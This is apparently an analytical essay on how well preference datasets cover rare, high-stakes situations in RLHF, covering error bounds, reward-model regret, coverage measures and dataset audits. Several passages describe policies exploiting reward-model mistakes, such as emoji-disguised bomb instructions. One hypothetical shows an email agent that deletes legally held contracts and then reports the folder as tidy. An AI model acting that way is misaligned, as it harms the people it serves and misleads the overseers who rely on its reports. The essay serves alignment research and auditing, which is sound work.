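Assuming equal error rates is also optimistic. Suppose that nothing the model learns in one class helps in another, and that the error rate in a class is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ comparisons from that class. A million random comparisons bring the everyday error rate down to 0.1 percent, but the rare class gets only one of them, so its error rate stays near 100 percent. The rare class then causes about a thousand times as much expected harm as everything else. Learning from other classes would reduce that figure, as would deliberately collecting more comparisons from the rare class.

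The standard guarantees obscure the problem by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* includes a term of order $S/N$, where $S$ is the number of possible situations and $N$ the number of records. This term accounts for situations in which the data never shows the best action, and it remains even if an expert produced every record. With rewards between 0 and 1, missing a one-in-a-million situation lowers the average reward by at most a millionth. To include an error with a loss of a million, a developer would have to divide every reward by a million. An average loss of 0.1 on the old scale would then be $10^{-7}$ on the new one. If the number of records needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed average loss, keeping the loss below that limit takes a trillion times as many records.

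Some high-stakes situations are common enough to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01 percent contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 50 of the first kind and 10 of the second. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update raised the share of acceptable responses from 77 to 91 percent. The same improvement on all messages with signs of suicidal thoughts in ordinary use would raise ChatGPT's overall share of acceptable responses by only 0.007 percentage points. Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI tests them separately as well as measuring real use.

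Even the frequency $p_k$ is hard to measure. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary messages would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case of possible psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a rare disease.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million agent tool calls, which the company's own model, Claude, classified. About 0.8 percent, or some 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. A random sample of agent traffic would therefore contain plenty of irreversible actions, but harmful ones may be far rarer, because the category includes usually harmless actions such as sending an email to a customer.

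At the scale of a popular model, even very rare situations come up daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion requests a day, a class of situations that makes up one in a million requests comes up about 1,000 times, and a 1 percent error rate produces ten very serious errors. A test set of 1,000 randomly chosen requests has a 0.1 percent chance of including even one such situation.

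Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by estimating, for each test query, how probable a harmful response is, even if none has occurred. They extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the test to the highest in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method requires test queries and real ones to come from the same distribution, so it doesn't help with kinds of situations that the test lacks. If failures are rare enough, even billions of samples may contain none, as the nonprofit Alignment Research Center explains in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*.

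### Why retraining protects only against low-stakes errors

Developers can often wait for a mistake, collect judgments about it and retrain. In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, considers when this is good enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain.

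Stiff replies from an email agent are a low-stakes failure. When a new kind of customer appears, the agent may write badly for a week, but the developer can label the replies and retrain the model with little harm done. Nobody has to anticipate the new customers, because the data soon includes them. But if the agent deletes a folder of contracts needed as evidence in a court case, retraining can prevent a second deletion but can't recover the evidence. And when a class of requests makes up only a millionth of the total, the developer may not see an example from it until one has already caused a catastrophe.

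Christiano also gives a formal version. Let $b$ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from the latest data, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of at most the order of $bk\sqrt{T}$. The average loss per decision is then of order

$$\frac{bk\sqrt{T}}{T}=\frac{bk}{\sqrt{T}}$$

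which shrinks the longer the model is in use. With $b=1$, $k=1{,}000$ and ten billion decisions, this comes to 0.01. With $b$ equal to a million it comes to 10,000, and getting back to 0.01 would take a trillion times as many decisions. The mathematics behind the bound applies to convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. Christiano argues only informally that neural networks should behave similarly.

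Whether an error is low-stakes depends on the setting as well as the action. If the email system keeps deleted messages for 30 days and someone reviews deletions every week, deleting the folder may be a low-stakes error. People must also recognize an error to correct it. Christiano warns that things could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

For events too bad to allow even once, *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes scoring the probability of a catastrophe separately from the reward if none occurs. In the sum $H$, by contrast, enough small improvements to everyday replies can make up for a destroyed folder.

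Suppose a developer accepts a 1 percent chance of any catastrophe in a billion requests, about 1,000 of which belong to the rare class. The error rate in that class must then be below about one in 100,000. To confirm that rate with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need about 300,000 responses from the class without an error. Collecting that many through random sampling would take about 300 billion requests. In Christiano's proposal, a judge assesses invented situations as well as real ones, so training on catastrophes can begin before the model is in use.

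### Small reward errors and large regret

A reward model can have a very low average error and still produce a poor policy when used for training. In a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) studied when this can happen. They measure a policy's regret from 0, for the best policy, to 1, for the worst. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has a low average error on the data, but the policy that maximizes its scores has high regret.

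A data distribution counts as safe, for a permitted error $\varepsilon$ and a permitted regret $L$, if the following holds for every reward model whose average error on the data is at most $\varepsilon$, as a fraction of the full range of rewards: any policy that maximizes the model's scores has true regret below $L$. A single reward model that violates this condition makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

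The first result is encouraging. If the data gives positive probability to every response in every situation, it is safe for some small enough $\varepsilon$. The difficulty is how small. Let $d_{\min}$ be the probability of the least common pair of situation and response in the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data is safe if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{h}{\sqrt{2}}\; d_{\min}\; L$$

For single decisions, $h$ is the range of average rewards that different policies can achieve, divided by the range of individual rewards, so it is never more than 1. With $d_{\min}$ at one in a million and a permitted regret of 0.1, the error must be below about $7\times10^{-8}$. If the error fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records, reaching that level would take about 200 trillion records.

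A single situation with three responses shows why the rarest response matters. The responses have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the second makes up a millionth of the data. If the reward model scores the second response slightly above 1 and gets everything else right, its average error is about $10^{-7}$. But the policy then always chooses the second response, so its regret is 0.1. No guarantee can therefore permit average errors much above $10^{-7}$, which is only $\sqrt{2}$ times what the bound permits.

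High stakes make the permitted error even smaller, because they widen the range of individual rewards. In the earlier case of a one-in-a-million class, individual rewards range over a million points, but a policy's average reward can vary by only about 2, with 1 from the rare class and 1 from everything else. That makes $h$ about $2\times10^{-6}$ and the permitted error at most about $1.4\times10^{-13}$. Suppose a reward model is perfect on everyday requests but reverses good and bad responses in the rare class. Its average error is only $10^{-6}$ if the class is as common in the data as in use, but the policy that maximizes its scores has a regret of one half.

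In practice a developer is more likely to fix a tolerance first, and many realistic datasets are then unsafe. If the responses of some bad policy together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data, a reward model with an error below $\varepsilon$ can make that policy look best. In the contracts example, deletions make up 0.1 percent of the data, so a reward model with a permitted average error of 1 percent could give deletion the highest score.

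Some settings have no safe distribution because they have at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no responses in common, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The probabilities in the data add up to one, so the responses of at least one of these policies have a total probability of $\varepsilon$ or less. If the permitted error is 1 percent, a hundred such policies are enough.

Fluri and colleagues argue that this condition is not unusual for chatbots, because a model can give the same harmful answer in many styles. Their example is a request for instructions to build a bomb. The data may teach the reward model to penalize answers that give the instructions in ordinary English, but hardly any answer in the data replaces every space with a cat emoji. If the reward model mistakenly gave that version a high score, its average error would barely change, and training could then exploit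 the mistake. An email agent could likewise destroy the contracts by deleting them or by shortening how long the server keeps old messages.

Adding situations does not solve this problem by itself. Fluri and colleagues prove that, in ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty, the data is unsafe whatever distribution of situations the developer chooses if every situation has a bad response that the reference policy gives rarely enough.

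The KL penalty fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. Suppose all other responses have equal scores and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the reference policy gives a bad response once in a thousand times, that response needs a score about 3.5 points higher than the others to take half of the probability after training. If the reference policy gives it once in a million times, it needs a score about 6.9 points higher. The necessary error only doubles, while comparisons that could reveal it become a thousand times rarer.

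### How much the worst case matters

All of these theorems are worst-case results, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition depends on whether a bad reward model exists, not on how likely training is to find it, and deep learning usually does better than its worst case. For example, a network that has learned to penalize bomb instructions in twenty languages will probably penalize them with cat emojis too. Fluri and colleagues describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. That seems fair, since the theorems show that a low average error does not guarantee that a dataset is safe, but they don't show how often real reward models fail.

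Fluri and colleagues also found a set of linear inequalities that the data distribution satisfies exactly when training without a penalty is safe. But a developer would need to know the true reward and every bad policy to write these inequalities down, so the test works only in toy problems.

How well a network handles situations missing from its data depends on what they share with the recorded ones. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes two groups of labelers. One judges helpfulness and writes ordinary requests, while the other judges harmlessness and writes requests meant to provoke harmful answers. The data can be used to predict how the first group would judge the second group's requests only if the two sets of requests overlap in their underlying features, though the wording need not match. Similarly, what a reward model learns from comparisons involving everyday files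 may carry over to contracts under a legal hold if some of those comparisons involve irreversible actions.

Reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but missing situations may not be the cause in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), where the prompts, responses and labeling rules all changed together. Some researchers try to make training less sensitive to such changes. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025) train models to handle prompts that differ from those in the data, and their reward models were more accurate on average on two unfamiliar datasets. *TPO* (2026), a variant of DPO, trains on small changes to the numerical representation of each prompt. Its guarantee still requires the data to cover the relevant differences between responses under every permitted change. A small change to a request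 to tidy a folder is also unlikely to have the same effect as adding a notice from the company's lawyers.

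## Estimating coverage from the data

The contracts example gave every probability in advance, but a developer with a real preference dataset has only the records. Chen and colleagues point out that records alone are not enough in general. The coverage profile and the KL divergence both depend on the probabilities of the data distribution, which are usually unknown.

Suppose two models each generate 100 responses to the contracts request. The first deletes the folder with probability 0.001 and the second never does. For a policy that deletes the folder half the time, the $L_1$ coefficient is about 250 with the first model's data and infinite with the second's. But there is about a 90 percent chance that the first model's responses contain no deletion ($0.999^{100}\approx 0.905$), and then the records don't distinguish the two cases.

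The problem is worse with free text because almost every response appears only once. Texts with probabilities of $10^{-50}$ and $10^{-80}$ will each appear once or not at all, so their counts can't be used to distinguish these probabilities. Available methods therefore either use extra information, such as a model's own probabilities, or estimate something narrower than coverage.

### When the probabilities are available

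Chen and colleagues make one exception for data from a model whose log-probabilities are available. They have in mind distillation, where one model learns from another's output. A preference dataset also qualifies if the developer sampled the responses from a model it still has. To find a response's log density ratio, the developer runs the text through the policy and the old model, adds up each model's log-probabilities for the tokens, and subtracts the old model's total from the policy's.

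It is better to estimate the average ratio from new samples from the policy than from the recorded responses. About 50 of 100 new samples would be deletions. Each deletion has a ratio of 500, even if the dataset contains none, because the old model still gives deletion a probability of 0.001. The estimated average would be about 250, give or take 25.

For long texts, that average becomes unreliable. If the natural logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the mean ratio is about 270,000 times the median, and nearly all of that mean comes from texts too rare to appear in the sample. The coverage profile is easier to estimate because it is a proportion, the share of responses above a given ratio. With 100 samples, its standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

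The log-probabilities must also reflect how the responses were sampled. Many systems drop the least likely tokens at each step. If the old model ran that way, it may have been unable to delete anything, in which case the true ratio is infinite even though the raw log-probabilities give 500. If several models supplied responses, the denominator should be the average of their probabilities, weighted by how many responses each supplied. Many public datasets contain responses from commercial models whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain.

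Even under ideal conditions, this method estimates only the response factor of the density ratio. The situation factor remains unknown because no model gives the probability of a situation, such as an employee's inbox containing a notice from the company's lawyers.

Without the data's probabilities, a developer can still compare candidate models. For each candidate, Chen and colleagues calculate the share of records to which a rival gives at least $N$ times the probability that the candidate does. They then choose the candidate whose largest share against any rival is smallest. On their graph task, this method picked better models for best-of-N sampling than the KL divergence did. But it only ranks models by how well they cover the data, and doesn't measure how well the data covers a policy.

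*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of $K$ attempts is correct, as a stand-in for coverage. Concentrating fine-tuning on examples the model had not yet learned well often raised pass@16 on math and coding tasks. After reinforcement learning, these models were up to 3.9 percentage points more accurate on a single attempt. A developer could use the same idea to look for a known bad action, by sampling the old model $K$ times on the contracts request and checking for deletions. With $K=100$, about one batch in ten would contain a deletion. The developer would need a reliable way to recognize the bad action, which is easy for a deleted folder but hard for bad legal advice.

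### Effective sample size

Fresh samples from the policy come without human judgments, so a developer may also want to know how much the existing records are worth. Effective sample size answers this as a number of samples from the policy that would be equally informative. Each recorded response gets a weight equal to its density ratio, $w_i=\pi(y_i)/\mu(y_i)$. The developer then divides the weights by their sum to get $\bar w_i$ and computes

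$$\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar w_i^2}$$

The formula gives $n$ if all $n$ weights are equal and 1 if one response has all the weight. For large samples it approaches $n/(1+\mathrm{Var}(w))$, where $1+\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the $L_1$ coefficient. In the contracts example, 100 records should therefore be equivalent to $100/250 = 0.4$ samples from the policy.

The formula almost never gives a figure near that. The table assumes that 90 of the 100 records show the model asking first.

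| Deletions in 100 records | How often this happens | Effective sample size | Average weight before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9% | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.2 | 10.5 |

The result is highest when the records contain nothing about half of the policy's behavior. Adding the first record of a deletion improves the data but lowers the result from 90 to 1.2.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces such failures to the approximations behind the formula. The exact effective sample size compares the variances of two estimates and can be as low as 0, but the formula never gives less than 1, so it cannot detect an estimate with infinite variance. In the paper's tests on pairs of normal distributions with different means, the formula always overstated the exact value, and by more as the means moved apart. The exact value is rarely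 practical to compute, because approximating the variance is usually harder than the original problem (*Advances in Importance Sampling*, 2021).

The formula also doesn't depend on what the samples contain. If a dataset consists of one response copied 1,000 times, the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 1,000. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) proposes a separate measure, the effective number of proposals, to detect redundancy among the distributions that supplied the samples. Preference data could have this problem if its responses came from several slightly different versions of one model.

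The effective sample size formula also doesn't depend on what the developer wants to learn. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which the data matches the target perfectly, so every weight is 1, but the goal is to estimate how often a rare event happens. If the event is a value more than four standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, 1,000 samples have a 94 percent chance of containing no such value, yet the effective sample size is still 1,000.

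They suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity of interest, which for a preference dataset could be the harm from an error. Suppose 10,000 records have equal weights, but 10 of them concern situations where an error does 1,000 times the usual harm. The ordinary effective sample size is 10,000, but the harm-weighted one is about 40. This improvement is easy to make for any dataset whose records include an estimate of harm. It does not help with a class that has no records, because there is no weight to multiply.

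The last column of the table gives a partial warning. The weights should average 1, but when the records contain no deletions they average only 0.5, because the kinds of response in the records make up only half of the policy's behavior. This check is impossible in many uses of importance sampling, where the probabilities are known only up to a constant, but it is possible here because a language model's probabilities add up to 1. The check works only for large gaps. If the policy deleted once in 100 responses, the average weight would be 0.99, and sampling noise would hide the difference from 1.

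### Telling two samples apart

For situations, a developer has no probabilities but may have two samples, one of prompts from the dataset and one of requests from real use. A classifier can learn to tell them apart. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives a probability $p$ that a situation came from real use, the estimated density ratio is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a kind of inbox is 100 times as common in use as in the data, an ideal classifier gives $p = 100/101$, or about 99 percent, and the ratio is 100. The same method works for responses when the log-probabilities are missing.

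A classifier trained to distinguish real use from the preference data has trouble with rare situations. In the earlier example, legal notices appear in one inbox in 1,000 in real use and one in 100,000 in the data. If the developer samples 10,000 inboxes from each source, about ten from real use will contain notices and probably none from the data will, which is not enough to tell a ratio of 100 from an infinite one. The classifier may not even learn to separate these inboxes from the rest, because treating them like the others raises its average loss by only about 0.0003, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing.

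The opposite problem arises when the samples differ in a trivial way. If every real request has a company signature at the bottom and no prompt in the dataset does, the classifier can separate the samples almost perfectly. Every ratio is then very large, even for requests that the reward model handles well.

The method also needs requests from real use, which don't exist before a model launches. Requests to an earlier model are the obvious substitute, but if that model could not delete files, few people will have asked it to clean up a folder.

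### Coverage of feature differences

Density ratios ignore generalization. A different measure includes it by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the simplest reward model described earlier. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze this case. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in record $i$. The records' coverage is summarized in a matrix, the covariance of these differences:

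$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^{\top}$$

For a new pair of responses whose features differ by $z$, the feature-covariance norm is

$$\|z\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}z}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the norm finite. The norm is small if many recorded pairs differ in the same direction as the new pair, and large if few do. With high probability, the reward model's error on the new difference is at most the norm times a factor that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The verdicts do not enter into $\Sigma$, so a developer can compute the norm before paying for any labels.

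Suppose the two features are whether a response finishes the task and whether it is irreversible. Asking is $(0,0)$, archiving is $(1,0)$ and deleting is $(1,1)$. If every record compares asking with archiving and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the norm is 1.0 for comparing archiving with asking and about 10 for comparing deleting with asking.

Sending an email and saving it as a draft differ only in irreversibility. Replacing a tenth of the records with comparisons between the two lowers the norm for deleting from 10 to 3.2, although the data still contains no deletions. Density ratios would not reflect this improvement.

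The norm also reveals gaps that counting would miss. One example is the earlier runs that either searched the mailbox and asked or did neither. With searching and asking as the two features and the same $\lambda$, the norm is 1.4 for doing both against doing neither, but 7.1 for searching without asking. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same matrix to measure coverage for whole runs.

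Zhu and colleagues show that if each response has its own feature, $\Sigma$ describes a network in which each comparison links two responses. The difference between two responses can be learned only if a chain of comparisons connects them. The earlier dataset compared asking with archiving, and deleting with forwarding. No chain connects deleting to asking, so the norm for that pair grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

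Zhu and colleagues apply the norm to a whole policy by averaging the features of its responses and subtracting a reference vector. Without the subtraction, a feature shared by every response would look uncovered because it cancels out of the difference between any two responses, even though it cannot affect which response is better. They recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

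The weak point is the choice of features. Without a feature for irreversibility, deleting and archiving would both be $(1,0)$, and both would have a norm of 1.0. In a language model, the features are usually the output of the last hidden layer. Nobody has listed what these features represent, and they change if the developer trains the whole network. The guarantee assumes that they stay fixed and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with a neural network.

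### Distance, novelty and disagreement

A simpler approach is to measure how far a new situation or response lies from the recorded ones in an embedding space, where a model represents each text as a list of numbers. This seems to fix the problem that density ratios treat every wording as a separate response. Chen and colleagues call for "semantic" notions of coverage that use a model's learned representations.

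Two texts can be close together in an embedding and still call for opposite actions. A notice that a legal hold has ended may differ by two words from a notice that it continues. If the embedding averages over all the words, a 20-word notice contributes only about 1 percent of the average for a 2,000-word inbox. Conversely, a harmless request in Finnish may be far from everything in the data even if the reward model scores responses to it correctly. Distance depends on what the embedding model learned to distinguish, which may not be what makes one response better than another.

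Prediction error is another signal of novelty. A developer creates a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce its output on the recorded texts. The second network's error tends to be low on similar texts and higher on unfamiliar ones. This method needs no labels or probabilities, but its scores have no natural unit, so an error of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any number of records. The second network may also generalize well enough to predict the output for an inbox with a legal notice, which would make the inbox look familiar even if the data contained no relevant comparison.

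A third signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained with different random seeds or on different samples of the records. If the models score a response differently, the data presumably does not determine its reward. Comparisons also do not determine the overall level of rewards, so *RewardUQ* (2026) trains its ensembles with an extra term that keeps rewards centered on zero. This prevents a difference in level alone from counting as disagreement. A harder problem is that reward models built from the same pretrained network and records may all make the same mistake.

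*RewardUQ* is also the broadest recent test of these measures. Its experiments trained reward models on three preference datasets, each with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. The scoring favored methods that gave high confidence to correct predictions and low confidence to wrong ones. A version of the feature-covariance norm did best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

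Both methods did much better with embeddings from a network already trained as a reward model. With embeddings from a general-purpose network, they did worse than methods that adjusted the network itself. This fits the theory, since the norm can measure coverage only along features that the network represents.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests whether reward models are more accurate on the examples that an uncertainty measure rates as most certain. Established measures generally beat random selection, but their results were inconsistent across three preference datasets. The paper's own method did best. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also reports better results for its own method, which gave higher uncertainty on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, while two earlier methods did not.

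An experiment in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also suggests that small differences in disagreement mean little. A "gold" reward model supplied the true scores. For ordinary responses, the disagreement between two reward models correlated at only -0.05 with the true score. Disagreement was a useful sign of a bad response only when it was high. The experiment measured response quality, not reward-model error.

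Different measures of coverage can give opposite results. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of $\beta$ and sampled its answers to math problems. As $\beta$ increased, the answers moved closer to the average embedding of the reward models' training data, which would suggest better coverage. But average disagreement among three reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09, which would suggest worse coverage. Three results would fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it is still a reason not to treat embedding distance as a substitute for disagreement.

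These experiments used general preference datasets and math problems, not agents that can take irreversible actions, so it is still unknown whether any of the measures predicts reward-model error in a case like the contracts request.

### Counting kinds of records

In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schweighofer and colleagues take the most basic approach, which is to count. They divide the number of distinct situation-action pairs in a dataset by the number in a reference dataset of the same size from the same task. In 6,750 training runs across six simple environments, methods that weren't constrained to stay near the data needed a high count to find a good policy, while constrained methods also did well on narrower data if it contained high rewards.

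The measure is useless when applied directly to text, because nearly every record is distinct and any dataset scores close to 1. The developer first has to group records into kinds, such as "deletes files" or "asks for permission". A typical 100 records from the contracts example then contain two of the three kinds. The score shows that something is missing, but it gives the missing kind the same weight as any other.

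How well such measures predict performance depends on the task. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of possible situations a dataset spans did not correlate with exploration or performance. But van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, found that coverage did correlate with performance in factory scheduling. Policies trained on random schedules even outperformed those trained on schedules from a genetic algorithm, a much stronger scheduling method.

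Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute this to two special properties of scheduling. The reward at each step exactly measures progress toward the goal, and every schedule takes the same number of steps. An email agent's work has neither property. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes measuring the amount of exploration in a fixed dataset as a difficult problem in itself.

### Estimating what is missing

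Statisticians can use a sample to estimate how often future observations will be of a kind the sample doesn't contain. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the sample size. If a developer sorts 10,000 requests into kinds and 300 kinds appear exactly once, about 3 percent of future requests from the same source should be of a kind not yet seen.

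The estimated share of unseen requests depends on how requests are grouped into kinds. If every text counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100 percent. The estimate also doesn't show what the unseen requests are, so a 3 percent estimate could represent unusual greetings or requests involving inboxes under a legal hold.

In the contracts example, a typical sample of 100 records contains about 90 requests for permission, 10 archivings and no deletions. No kind appears exactly once, so the estimated share of unseen kinds is zero. The true share is 0.1 percent, so the estimate is nearly right for the data, but the policy gives half of its probability to deletions.

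When the developer can name a kind of situation that is missing from the data, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common it is. If $n$ independent records contain no example, the situation's true frequency is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, because a higher frequency would produce at least one example more than 95 percent of the time. With 100 records, the limit is 3 percent. If the search finds only half of the examples present, the limit doubles to 6 percent.

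An upper limit on how often a response appears in the data also gives a lower limit on how bad the coverage is. The developer can sample the policy and find that it deletes about half the time. If deletions make up at most 3 percent of the data, the density ratio for deletions is at least 17 and the $L_1$ coefficient is at least 8.6. The 100 records are therefore worth at most about 12 samples from the policy, whereas the effective sample size formula gave 90 for the same records.

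The rule also applies to situations. If 100,000 records contain no legal notices, but one inbox in 1,000 has a notice in real use, such inboxes are at least 33 times as common in use as in the data. More records without an example raise these lower limits but never provide an upper limit, because the true frequency in the data could be zero.

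## Auditing a preference dataset for high-stakes situations

The rule of three can give an upper bound on how common a missing situation is, but only if someone has thought to look for it. An audit therefore starts with a list of the situations that matter. The auditor then counts how often each one appears in the dataset, checks its labels, and tests the trained models on it.

Before starting, the auditor needs a claim specific enough to test. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define such a claim as a statement of which system will do what, under which conditions, and with what pass mark. For example, an auditor can test the claim "When the inbox contains a legal notice, the agent deletes contract messages in fewer than one in 10,000 runs", but "The email agent is safe" is too vague. They also warn that evidence from one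 condition does not carry over to others, so passing this test would not show that the agent handles tax records correctly.

People outside the company that trained a model can rarely do all of this. Lambert points out that because commercial RLHF is closed, they cannot check whether a model behaves as the instructions given to its labelers specified. Most published findings are therefore about a few public datasets, especially Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which researchers have used to train more than 200 models.

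### Listing the situations

Hazard taxonomies usually sort requests by topic. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) sorts prompts into ten categories, including violence, privacy, deception and one for benign requests. This works well for identifying requests for something dangerous. But "clean up the contracts folder" is benign by topic and dangerous only because of a notice elsewhere in the inbox.

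Usage logs show what people ask for and how often. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest a small beta test when there are no past queries. Logs are weakest for rare situations, which a sample of ordinary requests will usually miss.

Automated search generates situations and keeps those in which the model does badly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes the tradeoff: simulating ordinary use keeps events at their usual frequency but misses rare ones, while searching finds extreme failures but doesn't show how likely they are. A search also finds only the failures its scoring rule can detect. If the rule scores only the agent's final message, an agent that deletes the contracts and reports that the folder is tidy will pass.

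For an agent, a developer can also start from the agent's tools when listing situations to check for. The email agent can search, send, archive and delete, and each action could go wrong under several conditions, such as a legal hold, a shared mailbox or a forged request. With ten such conditions, the four actions give 40 combinations to consider, most of which would not be on any topic list, though someone still has to think of the conditions.

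The overlap between two independently made lists gives a rough estimate of how many situations both missed. Suppose a taxonomy yields 40 situations and the logs yield 30, with 20 in common. The logs then contain half of the taxonomy's situations. If they also contain half of all situations, the total is 60, and ten of those are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Here the estimate is probably too low, because an obscure situation is likely to be missing from both lists.

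### Counting the records

Anthropic built HH from two kinds of conversation. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful response. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that the helpful part makes up about 73 percent of the data and covers subjects such as cooking, history and holidays. The harmless part shares almost no topics with it.

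Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the harmless part's prompts into ten clusters that appear to cover a broad range of hazards, including theft, drugs, violence, privacy and harmful pranks. The crowdworkers had no definition of harm to follow, however. Some asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. The records have no severity ratings, so training gives them all the same weight. The number of "harmless" records is therefore only an upper limit on the number of high-stakes ones, and is probably far above the true number. None of the ten clusters covers operating software for someone, a gap Anthropic later found in its own alignment data.

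Counting topics also ignores how the two responses in a record differ. A record about privacy is evidence of preferences about privacy only if its responses treat privacy differently. *SEAL* (2024) reports that about 0.6 percent of HH's winning responses and 1.2 percent of its losing responses breach someone's privacy. Between about 1,000 and 2,900 of the 160,800 pairs therefore contain exactly one response with a breach. The other pairs contain no direct evidence about whether a breach is worse than no breach.

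Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find such differences without choosing them in advance. They represent the two responses in each pair as lists of numbers and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then represents each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model reads examples of each feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep only descriptions that match the feature's behavior on new pairs.

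Movva and colleagues call these features measurable preferences, because labelers can express a preference only about something that varies. Finding them doesn't require any labels, so a developer can check whether the responses differ in the right ways before paying for judgments. How the responses are sampled strongly affects how they differ. The responses in PRISM came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model refuses. For another dataset, Community Alignment, a single model was asked for four responses with diverse values, and these responses differ more in content.

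An auditor can then use the labels to find which features predict the winner. In HH, 24 percent of pairs differ in whether the response gives direct advice or asks a clarifying question, and giving direct advice raises the predicted win rate by 7 percentage points. This preference is sensible when someone wants a recipe, but applied to the contracts folder, it would favor the agent that acts without asking.

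With only 32 features per dataset, the method finds common differences. The rarest in the published sample occurs in 4 percent of a dataset. To look for a rare difference, an auditor can write its description first and have a language model check each pair for it. Movva and colleagues did this when they compared datasets, using 10,000 random pairs from each. If one pair in 100,000 involves an irreversible action, a sample that size has about a 10 percent chance of including one, so the auditor would have to search the whole dataset.

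Total size is a poor guide to coverage. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four preference datasets on size, resistance to wrong labels, and how much the two responses in each pair differ. Reward models trained on 10,000 records from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, scored higher on RewardBench's safety section than models trained on 140,000 records from HH. For most datasets and task types, adding records of the same kind did not improve benchmark results.

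Shen and colleagues' third measure is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two responses, which is close to 1 when the texts are alike. HH has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. They expected pairs with a similarity below 0.8 to be more informative, but training on them clearly helped only the smallest model, with 350 million parameters. Like other embedding distances, cosine similarity also doesn't show which differences matter.

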